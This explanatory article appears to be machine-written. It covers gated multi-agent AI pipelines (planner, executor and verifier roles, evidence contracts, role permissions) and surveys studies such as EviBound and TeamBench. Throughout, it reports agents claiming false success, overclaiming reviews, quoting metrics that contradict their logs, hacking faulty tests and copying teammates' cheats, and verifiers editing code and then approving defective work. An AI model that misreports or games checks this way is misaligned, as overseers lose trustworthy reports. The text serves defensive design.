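# Approval and Verification Gates in Multi-Agent AI Pipelines: Separating Planning, Execution and Reflection

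## What a gated pipeline is and where the idea comes from

In computing, a pipeline is a fixed sequence of stages, each taking the previous stage's output as its input. A gated pipeline adds gates, which are points that work cannot pass without a binding verdict. In systems built from AI agents, designers usually place one gate before the work begins, to examine the plan, and another after it ends, to compare the result with the evidence. They do so because agents sometimes report a job as finished, or quote a figure for it, when no file or log supports the claim.

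### The single-agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent combines a model, called its backbone model, with the software that lets it act, which engineers call the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for what the model reads, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and state, and a layer for verification and governance. Several agents can share one backbone and differ only in their instructions and tools. A builder can also replace the backbone without changing the checks around it, or change the checks and keep the backbone.

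The model acts through tool calls, which are pieces of structured text that name a program and its inputs. The harness runs the program and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, gives a small example in which the model calls a tool to list the files in a folder, the harness produces the list, and the model uses it to choose what to do next. An agent may make hundreds of such calls before it answers the user.

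*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design from which most current agents descend. A ReAct agent alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ, which holds every observation and action so far, and picks its next action from a set *A* according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so writing a thought also counts as an action. A thought changes only the context. For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer.

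The most important action here is finish, which the same model picks from the same context, just as it picks a search. Nothing tests the answer before it leaves the loop. Codex works the same way in this respect. According to Bolin, its loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, such as a confirmation that it has added the requested file.

Outside evidence does help while the work is going on. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 attempts at questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, half from ReAct and half from the same model reasoning without tools. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. These percentages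 come from a 2022 model and are a poor guide to present systems, although ReAct's loop has aged much better than the model.

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, object to the structure of ReAct agents. They point out that a single model chooses the strategy, chooses each action, formats it, and judges whether the result is good enough. No component outside the loop can reject its output. A program that calls such an agent receives either a plausible answer or nothing, and cannot tell whether an answer is sound.

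### Splitting the work and adding gates

The remedy is to take some of those responsibilities away from the model that does the work. A planner turns the goal into tasks and states what counts as success. An executor carries out the tasks by running code, calling tools or writing text. A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether to accept the finished work. Reflection diagnoses a failed or finished attempt and produces advice for a retry or the next plan. Each role can belong to one agent or a group.

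Afoud and Wu define verification by four conditions. The verdict must come from a component distinct from the producer, and the controlling program must enforce it so that the producer cannot ignore it. Each check must belong to one level of the specification, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. The number of rejections must also have a limit, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed. The enforcement condition separates verification from reflection, which gives advice that the producer may ignore. Afoud and Wu use "gate" only for checks written in ordinary code and call a model that checks a "judge". In the wider and more common sense, a gate is any point where a person, a model or code gives a binding verdict, so a second agent's review is a gate only if its verdict is binding.

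AI companies also build systems like this. In one that Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator wrote the software, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and graded it. Before each block of work, the generator and the evaluator had to agree on what would count as done. The block failed if any score fell below its fixed threshold.

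### One task under three designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to train an image classifier, which sorts photographs into categories, and to report its accuracy, the share of photographs it sorts correctly.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, uses two accuracy figures to illustrate what can happen when no gate stands between execution and reporting. The agent writes training code, runs it and sends the user one line, "Training complete, accuracy 94.3%." The metrics file from that run records an accuracy of 76.2%, but the user has no particular reason to open it.

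With a verification gate, a checker opens the metrics file after training, compares its accuracy figure with the one in the report, and sends the report back. The executor corrects it, and the user reads "Accuracy 76.2%." This is a large improvement, but it depends on the checker comparing the numbers. A checker that only confirmed that a metrics file existed would have let 94.3% through. The corrected report also doesn't say which photographs the figure refers to. Accuracy on the photographs the classifier learned from usually overstates how well it will do on new ones, and nobody specified beforehand which set to use. The checker can either accept the number as it stands or choose a standard after seeing the result and send the job back, when the computing time has already been used.

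An approval gate moves that argument to the start. The planner's first draft asks the executor to train the classifier and report good accuracy. The gate rejects it because no checker could decide whether the work met that criterion. The second draft asks for a run that ends without an error, a saved model, and a metrics file that gives accuracy on 2,000 photographs kept out of training. Training starts only after the gate accepts this list, which Chen calls an evidence contract. After training, the verification gate checks the run against the same list, and the user reads: "Accuracy 76.2% on 2,000 held-out photographs, from the metrics file of run 41." If the run had crashed, the user would learn that there was no result.

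The classifier is no better for any of this. Its accuracy is 76.2% under all three designs, and only the report changes.

### How EviBound arranges the parts

EviBound, Chen's system for automated machine-learning research, makes the pattern more explicit than most. It has a planning team, an execution team and a reflection service. The planning team's four agents (Strategic Leader, Empirical Validation Lead, Critical Evaluator and Research Advisor) read the results of earlier cycles and write new tasks, with acceptance criteria, into a file. The execution team has three agents (Ops Commander, Quality & Safety Monitor and Infrastructure Reviewer). A task then moves through numbered phases.

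| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The system starts up and the planning team hands its tasks over |
| 3 | The execution agents propose code for the task |
| 4 | Approval gate: all three execution agents must accept the evidence contract |
| 5 | The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment |
| 6 | Verification gate: a program looks up the recorded evidence |
| 7 | Verified results go into the report |

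Phases 4, 5 and 6 each have a retry phase attached, which Chen numbers 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The reflection service runs alongside phases 3 to 6 and reads error messages, logs and metrics as they appear. It has read-only access to the execution, and its advice consists of a proposed patch with a confidence score, a risk estimate, and a recommendation to retry, escalate or abort. It also stores lessons for the planning team's next cycle.

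The same three agents propose the code in phase 3 and vote in phase 4, so the approval gate is closer to an internal review than to an outside inspection. The more independent check comes in phase 6, where the verdict depends on what a program finds in MLflow, a widely used tool for recording machine-learning experiments.

### Precedents in accounting, security and engineering

Bookkeepers divided work in this way long before computers. Under a maker-checker rule, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. A clerk who prepares a voucher may not issue the cheque for it, but may issue cheques for vouchers prepared by colleagues. The rule is meant to stop one person from both making a false entry and completing the payment, whether by fraud or by mistake. Because it applies to each transaction separately, it does not require employees who only check.

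In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described a computing version called "separation of privilege" and credited the observation to R. Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which also applies to gates, is that a system should refuse access unless something grants it. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions lets things through and may go unnoticed. Chen applies the same default to reports,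 treating every claim as unverified until evidence proves it.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about who may read or change stored information. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed the accountants' concern, whether the records are right. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that security research had favoured the defence establishment's need for confidentiality at the expense of commerce's need for integrity. Their policy rested on separation of duties, an audit trail, and well-formed transactions, meaning that users may change data only through procedures that keep the records consistent. A verification gate that reads logged evidence before letting a result into a report draws on all three.

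The approval gate has a different origin, in systems engineering, where engineers have long held that a project should decide how to test a requirement when it writes the requirement. The textbook chapter *Verification* calls for specifying how to verify each requirement during requirements analysis, and adds that a requirement nobody can verify is not legitimate. The V-model is a diagram of this approach, with specifications descending the left arm of the V and tests rising along the right. Each test is matched to the specification opposite it: unit tests to the detailed design, integration tests to the architecture, and acceptance tests to the requirements. SEBoK's *Vee Life Cycle Model* adds that the project puts its successive plans, specifications and products under formal change control, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. These practices were motivated by the fear of discovering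 problems late. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, recommended looking for problems early in a project, while they are still fairly easy to handle.

Afoud and Wu explicitly use the V-model as their template, and its structure fits well. The accounting precedent fits less well, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, which two clerks don't usually do, even though they can collude. Afoud and Wu give this as the reason the model judges in their pilot study were weak, since the judge and executor were the same small model.

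### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim can be unsupported, meaning that the evidence for it is missing from where it should be, without being false. Annotators for FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that Yao and colleagues used, separate the two by marking each statement as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information either way.

Chen's examples include both unsupported and contradicted claims. If an agent marks a task as done but there is no record of a run and no output file, the claim is unsupported. It might still be true, since the agent may have done the work and failed to log it. By contrast, the metrics file contradicts the 94.3% figure, and a log showing that the graphics processor ran out of memory contradicts a report that training converged. The literature on gates uses "hallucinated claim" for both kinds, meaning a reported result whose evidence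 is missing or contradicts it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, that the model made something up.

True claims without support are not rare. In the hand-labelled sample from Yao and colleagues, 14% of the correct answers the model gave without tools rested on invented facts or reasoning, as did 6% of ReAct's correct answers. A strict gate would reject those answers even though they were right, and most builders would probably want it to, since nobody could have known they were right.

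The opposite case, in which both gates pass work that is wrong, is more troublesome. Suppose the 2,000 held-out photographs carry wrong labels, or some of them slipped into the training set. The metrics file exists and the number in the report matches it, so both gates pass the work even though the accuracy is wrong. Afoud and Wu concede that checks in ordinary code, though they give the same verdict every time, pass any error they do not test for. One of their test questions asked for the son of an Italian navigator who explored a certain coast for England. Of the four steps in the plan, the first returned the right place, the second returned the wrong man, and the third built on the second and arrived at James Cook. All three results were of the expected type and appeared in a passage that the agent had retrieved, so every check passed them. The pilot did not check how the steps fitted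 together, which could have caught the error because the third step needed a region and the second had supplied a person.

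## The failures that separate roles are meant to catch

Mislabeled photographs get past both gates, but many failures in agent systems are much cruder, and a simple check by another component would stop them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the list of failures that later studies usually start from.

### A catalogue of failed runs

Cemri and colleagues collected traces, the full records of what each agent wrote and did, from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Expert annotators read the traces without a fixed list of categories, noted what had gone wrong, and grouped their notes into 14 failure modes. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For the latest version, from October 2025, a language model applied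 the 14 labels to more than 1,600 traces.

The modes fall into three categories. System design accounts for about 44% of the failures, such as agents disobeying the task, repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop. Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%, for instance when one agent ignores what another has told it. The remaining 23.5% concern verification. The system stopped too early in 6.2% of all failures, checked too little or not at all in 8.2%, and checked but reached the wrong verdict in 9.1%. For example, ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles of a software company, produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although it didn't handle the rules of chess correctly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives different shares for these categories, 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, from an earlier set of about 200 traces.

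Each share is a proportion of the failures, so a builder can't use it to estimate how often a run will fail. The shares also come from GPT-4o-generation models and are best treated as historical data.

A failure's category also doesn't determine which check would have stopped it. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new word each day and no fixed word bank, but it wrote a program with a fixed word list. They classify this as disobeying the task, a system design failure, yet a verifier that compared the finished program with the request would have caught it. The 23.5% therefore probably underestimates what better verification could catch. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, allows several labels for one failure because several causes can interact.

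### Success reported without evidence

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the environment shows otherwise. The study used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can check whether a task was completed by inspecting the apps' databases. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, false success made up 75.8% of failures. Agents read the state of an app, changed nothing, and reported the job as done. This happened more often on the easier tasks, where agents stopped after very little exploration.

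An agent can also claim to have done more work than it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. Agents were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted in runs where they overclaimed.

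The verification gate is meant to catch both cases, but checking only that a review document exists isn't enough, because the agent can produce one without opening every required file. To catch the unread file, the gate has to compare the list of required files with the harness's log of files the agent opened. Even then, opening a file is weak evidence that the agent read it carefully.

### A number that differs from the log

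A model can report 94.3% when the logged figure is 76.2% because it writes its report as new text, and nothing ensures that the two figures match unless the harness copies the number from the log. After several runs, the model may also report a real figure from the wrong run.

The remedy is to compare every reported value with the raw result file. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes this comparison in an audit checklist, which also covers whether every function mentioned in the report exists in the code.

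Builders can miss this comparison even when they check metrics. In Chen's protocol for EviBound's verification gate, the program looks up a required metric in the log and tests whether it is within the range the contract allows. If the contract allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%, a logged 76.2% passes, and no step checks the 94.3% in the agent's prose. Having a program insert the logged number into the report would prevent this mismatch. Correct numbers can also mislead. One AI-written paper in the *ScientistOne* (2026) audit presented a cost as a score to maximise, so the worst result looked like the best.

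### Success criteria that nobody can check

A planner writes its criteria before the work exists, and a language model asked for metrics will readily list many. In one of Chen's tasks, training a model that matches images with text, the contract named eight metrics but the training code recorded only five. With only a verification gate, the system trained the model, found three metrics missing and rejected the work. With an approval gate as well, the system detected before training that no code would produce those three, cut the contract to the other five, and then trained the model. In another task, the contract had a placeholder instead of the run's identifier, so the later lookup could not find the run.

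In both tasks the verification gate stopped the claim, and the approval gate prevented a wasted run. A vague criterion such as "good accuracy" does more harm, because a verifier may approve the work without scrutiny.

The repair in the first task also carries a risk. Cutting a contract down to what the code already records makes it checkable, but in doing so a planner could drop the one measurement the user cared about. A gate that checks only the contract's form would still approve it.

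### An early error that later steps inherit

When one step takes its input from another, a wrong result looks like any other input. The question about the navigator's son, which Afoud and Wu took from a benchmark of questions that need several linked lookups, illustrates this. It asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored for England the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. Esparza came from Mexico, so the continent is North America. John Cabot explored its east coast for England, and his son was Sebastian Cabot. The planner broke the question into four steps.

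| Step | Task in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the region of Ignacio Esparza's birth | Guadalajara, in the Mexican state of Jalisco (correct) |
| 2 | Take the person whose name is linked to the region from step 1, and identify that person's father, a navigator | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| 3 | Name the explorer of the east coast of the region from step 2 | James Cook (wrong) |
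| 4 | Find the navigator who bears the name from step 3 | No answer; the agent searched until its budget ran out |

Guadalajara, Caviglia and Cook all passed the program's checks because each check compared a result only with its own step, not with the user's question. Steps 2 and 3 each required a person, and each returned one. The check on the final answer never ran because step 4 produced no answer.

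Afoud and Wu trace the fault to the plan. The pilot's plan checks looked at structure, such as duplicate steps and references to steps that did not exist, and this plan passed them. Afoud and Wu propose also checking whether the steps fit together. Step 2 yields a person but step 3 needs a region, so a program could reject the chain there and send it back to the planner. The mismatch is visible in the plan's wording, so an approval gate could apply the same test before the first search. The plan also has no step that asks for the son, and noticing that would probably take a model or a person.

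The outcome here was fairly harmless because the agent gave no answer. In Afoud and Wu's informal runs with larger models, the agent sometimes settled on a plausible but wrong name and returned a fluent answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantive evidence.

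A coordinator that reads intermediate work before passing it on should limit the damage from errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In the independent teams, agents worked apart and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator handed out the work and cross-checked the results. Relative to a single agent, errors were amplified 17.2 times in the independent teams and 4.4 times in the centralized ones.

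These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced while working. They are not counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0% and centralized teams 46.3%. Adding a coordinator roughly made up for the loss from splitting the work, but centralized teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. In a regression that controlled for other features of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

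The breakdown by error type is better evidence for a coordinator. The rate of context omission, where an agent fails to use something that came up earlier, was 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones. But the orchestrator both assigned and checked the work, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of the two. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old.

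### An agent approving its own work

When a model checks its own answer, as in a ReAct loop, its context still contains the source of any error, such as a misread passage or a false assumption. Afoud and Wu argue that such a check can only produce agreement, which adds no information, or disagreement without evidence.

Longer reasoning does not remove the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, had the highest false-success rate, 79%, on a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Its reasoning traces contained arguments that the task was complete but no checks of whether it was.

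The usual remedy is a separate verifier with a binding verdict, but a second agent may not judge independently. ChatDev's reviewers let the chess program through. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another forecasting case, in which agents criticised one another's estimates and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A verifier's independence also depends on what it reads. Afoud and Wu's full design, which their pilot only partly implements, shows a model judge the work and the matching part of the specification but never the executor's transcript, so the executor's justification cannot sway it.

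### One agent copying another's shortcut

Agents in a team can often read each other's earlier work, so a bad solution can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, each with its design, predictions and analysis plan filed before it began. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. They used six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

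Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiments, a shared file showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

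Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when it had been accepted.

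Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission. Among single agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. The record may also supply a method, because the cheat was the only passing code agents could see. That would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. The experiment is therefore an extreme case, since honest work can pass the tests in most projects.

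Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Handing the work to a new agent seems to help. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% compared with 32%.

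In a pipeline, then, a verdict also affects whoever reads it next. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Afoud and Wu's design would do something similar by keeping rejected attempts out of memory and storing only the reason for each rejection, but the pilot did not include this part either.

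### What neither gate catches

In Vaid's experiments, the automated check accepted cheating and rejected honest work, and an honest agent could only report the faulty test. Running a known correct solution against the tests beforehand could expose such a fault. A gate that checks only the contract would miss it, because the criterion as written is checkable.

A wrong goal gets through in much the same way. Suppose the user of the image classifier needs it for security cameras at night, but the planner writes a contract that specifies accuracy on daytime photographs. The contract is checkable, the executor meets it, and the report matches the log. Reflection is unlikely to help, because it diagnoses attempts against the same criteria. Somebody who knows what the user needs has to read the criteria, ideally before the work starts.

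| Failure | Where a pipeline should catch it | What the check has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success reported without evidence | Verification gate | Look up the file, log entry or changed state that the work should have left |
| A number that differs from the log | Verification gate | Compare the reported value with the recorded one |
| Criteria that nobody can check | Approval gate | Confirm that the run will record something for each criterion |
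| An inherited error | Approval gate for steps that do not fit together; verification gates between steps for wrong results | Compare what each step yields with what the next one needs, and with the original question |
| An agent approving its own work | Verification gate with a separate verifier | Judge the evidence without relying on the executor's account |
| A copied shortcut | Verification gate, in part | Run hidden tests before accepting work, and control what enters the shared record |
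| A wrong goal | Neither gate | Have a person compare the criteria with the user's need |
| A faulty evaluator | Neither gate | Audit the tests and labels, and give agents a way to report a fault |

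## Dividing the roles and enforcing the division

A pipeline can keep an agent from approving its own work by dividing three powers among its roles so that no role holds all three: reading the full specification, changing the work, and certifying the result.

### Who may do what

TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, divides roles in this way. Yubin Kim, who also led the study of 260 agent configurations, released it with colleagues at MIT and Google in May 2026. Each task has a full specification and a shorter brief, and each role has fixed permissions.

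| Permission | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full specification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the brief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the working files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the working files | No | Yes | No |
| Run commands | No | Yes | No |
| Write test logs | No | Yes | No |
| Read test logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send messages to other roles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the verdict | No | No | Yes |

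The most important division is between changing code and certifying it. A verifier that can edit code may repair a fault and then certify its own repair without an independent check. Without edit permission, it has to describe the fault and send the work back to the executor.

There is less reason to hide the specification from the executor. The benchmark hides it so that the planner has something to contribute. In a production pipeline, the executor can usually read the specification too, because it still can't certify anything. The verifier's tests should still be hidden, because an agent that sees a test can tailor its code to pass it.

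The setup in the table also lets an executor log a test it never ran, because the executor writes the test logs and a verifier that can't run commands has to rely on them. For the image classifier, it would be safer if the harness wrote the metrics file and the verifier ran its own tests on a disposable copy of the trained model.

### Instructions, permissions and separate histories

The easiest way to separate roles is to describe them in each agent's prompt, as ChatDev and most other multi-agent frameworks do. The verifier's prompt includes an instruction not to edit the code, but the verifier has the same tools and files as the executor, so the separation depends on the model following that instruction.

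File and tool permissions let the harness enforce the rule. Before a tool runs, the harness checks which role is calling it and which file it would touch, and returns an error if the role lacks permission. An agent that can run shell commands may get around this check, for instance by having a script write the file. Containers prevent this by isolating the agent in a separate file system, where the harness chooses which folders appear. TeamBench gives each role its own container. The executor can't open the specification because its container doesn't include that file, and the verifier's copy of the code is read-only.

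Separate message histories limit the information an agent receives. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a common arrangement in which a subagent works in its own context window and returns only its result. A verifier with its own history does not receive the executor's justifications, as in Afoud and Wu's design. But it may still be able to write to every file, so a pipeline also needs permission limits.

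TeamBench compared roles set only by prompts with enforced roles on 25 tasks, using models from three companies. Teams with prompted roles passed 42.7% of 150 runs, and teams with enforced roles passed 40.5% of 148, a difference that chance could easily produce. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt forbade it, compared with 72 times under enforcement. Enforcement blocks these edits, but without it they can succeed, and the verifier then certifies code that it wrote.

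Agents broke role rules about as often with enforcement (6.2% of turns on average) as with prompts (6.4%). Enforcement seems to help by stopping one kind of violation, the kind that undermines the verdict. The pass rate doesn't show this, so an auditor should ask for a log of which role wrote to which file.

The same experiment included teams that kept the enforced permissions but shared one message history. They passed 48.0% of the 102 runs that finished, or 32.7% of all runs if the unfinished ones count as failures. A usage limit at one provider cut off many of the unfinished runs, so it remains unclear whether separate histories help or hurt.

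### Critics with a veto

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial-analysis product that its authors' company, Isotopes AI, built from more than 50 specialised agents. A planner writes the plan and its acceptance criteria, and the user must approve both. Other agents then write and run code, and critics judge the output against the criteria.

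Each critic covers one area, such as code, charts or the final output, and can reject work on its own. The critics don't vote, so the others can't overrule a rejection. Rejected work goes back to the agents that produced it, which try again under the same plan. After repeated rejections, the user has to step in. An agent that writes code can't declare it finished, even if the code passes its automated tests.

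An ordinary program decides which agent acts next and filters what each one receives. Planners receive the user's request and background material, executors receive the steps of the plan and earlier outputs, and critics receive the execution results. When a task succeeds on the third attempt, the managing agents receive only the approved output. This keeps their context short, but they can't tell a result that passed easily from one that barely passed.

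Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 customer sessions. In 130 of them, the first attempt passed every critic. In the other 392, at least one critic sent work back. The code and chart critics resolved 344 of these and the critic of the final output resolved 7. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41, so the reported success rate is 92.1%.

Success here means only that the user didn't reject the result, and a user may not notice a wrong figure in a plausible analysis. The sessions also have no comparison group. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say the system cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%, but the 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic objected to a draft. Some of those objections concerned syntax errors and misused programming interfaces, which a single agent would often discover by running its code. Others may have been mistaken, and the study could not measure how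 often critics rejected sound work.

The only direct comparison with a single agent used one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report and finding a known $40 discrepancy. The team found it in 18 of 20 trials, and a single unnamed model found it in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the gap could be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.14). The team also had its own tools, models and retries, so the result can't be credited to the veto alone.

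A smaller test supports the case against self-approval. When the researchers asked the single model to verify its answer in five trials where it had found the discrepancy, it switched to a wrong answer in three.

### Removing one role at a time

TeamBench comes closer to isolating what each role contributes. It has 851 task templates: 650 from GitHub bug reports, 161 written for the benchmark, 30 involving data science and 10 based on public accounts of technical incidents. Some templates supply several versions of a task, for 931 in all. A programmed grader runs a fixed list of checks on the finished work and gives a partial score from 0 to 1. A task passes only if every check succeeds.

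The benchmark runs each task under five conditions:

- **Solo:** one agent has the full specification, the working files and all the tools.
- **Restricted:** one agent has the tools and files but only the brief.
- **No Plan:** an executor and a verifier work without a planner.
- **No Eval:** a planner and an executor work without a verifier.
- **Full:** all three roles take part.

A measure called the Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI) combines three of the scores:

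TNI = (Full − Restricted) / max(ε, Solo − Restricted)

The numerator is what the team gains even though its executor can't read the specification, and the denominator is what a single agent gains from reading it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. At an index of 0, the team does no better than an agent with the brief alone. At 1, its three agents do only as well as a single agent with full access, and above 1 they do better than that agent.

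In one task with a high index, a program written in several languages failed to build. Only the specification identified which of three file layouts was correct. The restricted agent chose the wrong one and scored 0.10. The solo agent could read the specification but spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the program, and scored 0.45. In the full team, the planner relayed the correct layout, the verifier rejected two faulty attempts, and the team scored 1.00. The formula gives an index of about 2.6 for these scores, but TeamBench lists 2.00, perhaps because it caps the index.

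The largest comparison of the five conditions covered 155 tasks and used Gemini 3 Flash in every role. Adding the planner raised the mean partial score by 2.4 points out of 100, and removing the verifier raised it by 5.5 points. But a chart on the project's website, which covers 147 tasks, shows the team scoring the same with and without the verifier, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Overall, the full team beat the single agent by 0.5 points (*p* = 0.20), which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The team also made two to three times as many model calls, and a comparison at equal compute is pending.

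The results behind this average varied widely between tasks. On the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, the team gained 15.7 points. On the three fifths where it scored highest, the team lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points. For example, on a bug in Django, a web framework, the executor had written a patch that would have raised the team's score. The verifier then asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a test while adding it.

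Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Solo scores depend partly on luck, so some of the lowest-scoring tasks had unlucky runs that any second attempt would probably beat, and some of the highest-scoring tasks had lucky ones. Tasks with solo scores above 0.90 also leave very little room for improvement. The true gap between hard and easy tasks is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

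It's also unclear why teams do better on hard tasks. If they helped by passing on the specification, they should gain most where a single agent suffers most without it, but the correlation was negative. Single agents didn't seem to be running out of steps either, because the time they took was unrelated to their scores. Asking a single agent to plan first didn't reproduce the benefit. On 28 tasks, a single agent scored 0.640 with that instruction and 0.704 without it, while the full team scored 0.754.

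### Verifiers that approve defective work

In a separate experiment, TeamBench put three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, into the three roles in all 27 combinations. Of 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grader's score. The grader failed 778 of these, and the verifiers approved 384 of those failures (49.4%). The verifiers rejected only 6.6% of sound work overall, and less than 19% for every model.

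| Verifier's model | Defective work approved | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% |

The other 942 runs had no valid verdict, because of software errors, timeouts or a verifier that never finished. Counting each of them as defective work that the gate blocked lowers the share of defective work approved to 22.3%. This is the right figure for a pipeline that blocks anything without a verdict, but it overstates how well the verifiers catch defects, because it credits them with stopping work they never judged.

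Verifiers failed in several ways. Some approved the work in a single line, and some explained why it was complete without checking it. Others ignored the executor's evidence and tried to change the code themselves.

The graders make mistakes too, so some of the "defective" work may have been sound. Of the 90 tasks behind the public leaderboard, 58 had a solution known to pass the grader. On a subset of 57 tasks that passed this and other checks, verifiers approved 38.7% of the work that the grader failed. This is probably a fairer estimate of the false approval rate, but it is still far too high for a gate.

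These verifiers were limited because they couldn't run the code. The evaluator in Anthropic's coding harness could use the finished program, but it had a similar tendency at first. Its developer, whom InfoQ (2026) names as Prithvi Rajasekaran, watched it find real faults, explain them away as minor, and approve the work. Anthropic reports that separating the evaluator from the generator did not remove this leniency, but that it was far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

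The finding that teams do better without a verifier also depends heavily on the model. The 155-task comparison used only Gemini 3 Flash, the worst of the three verifiers. A team with a better verifier might well have scored lower without it.

### Solo and team scores by model

The leaderboard gives the percentage of the 90 tasks that each model passed, so one task is worth about 1.1 points.

| Model | Solo | Restricted | No Eval | Full |
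|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
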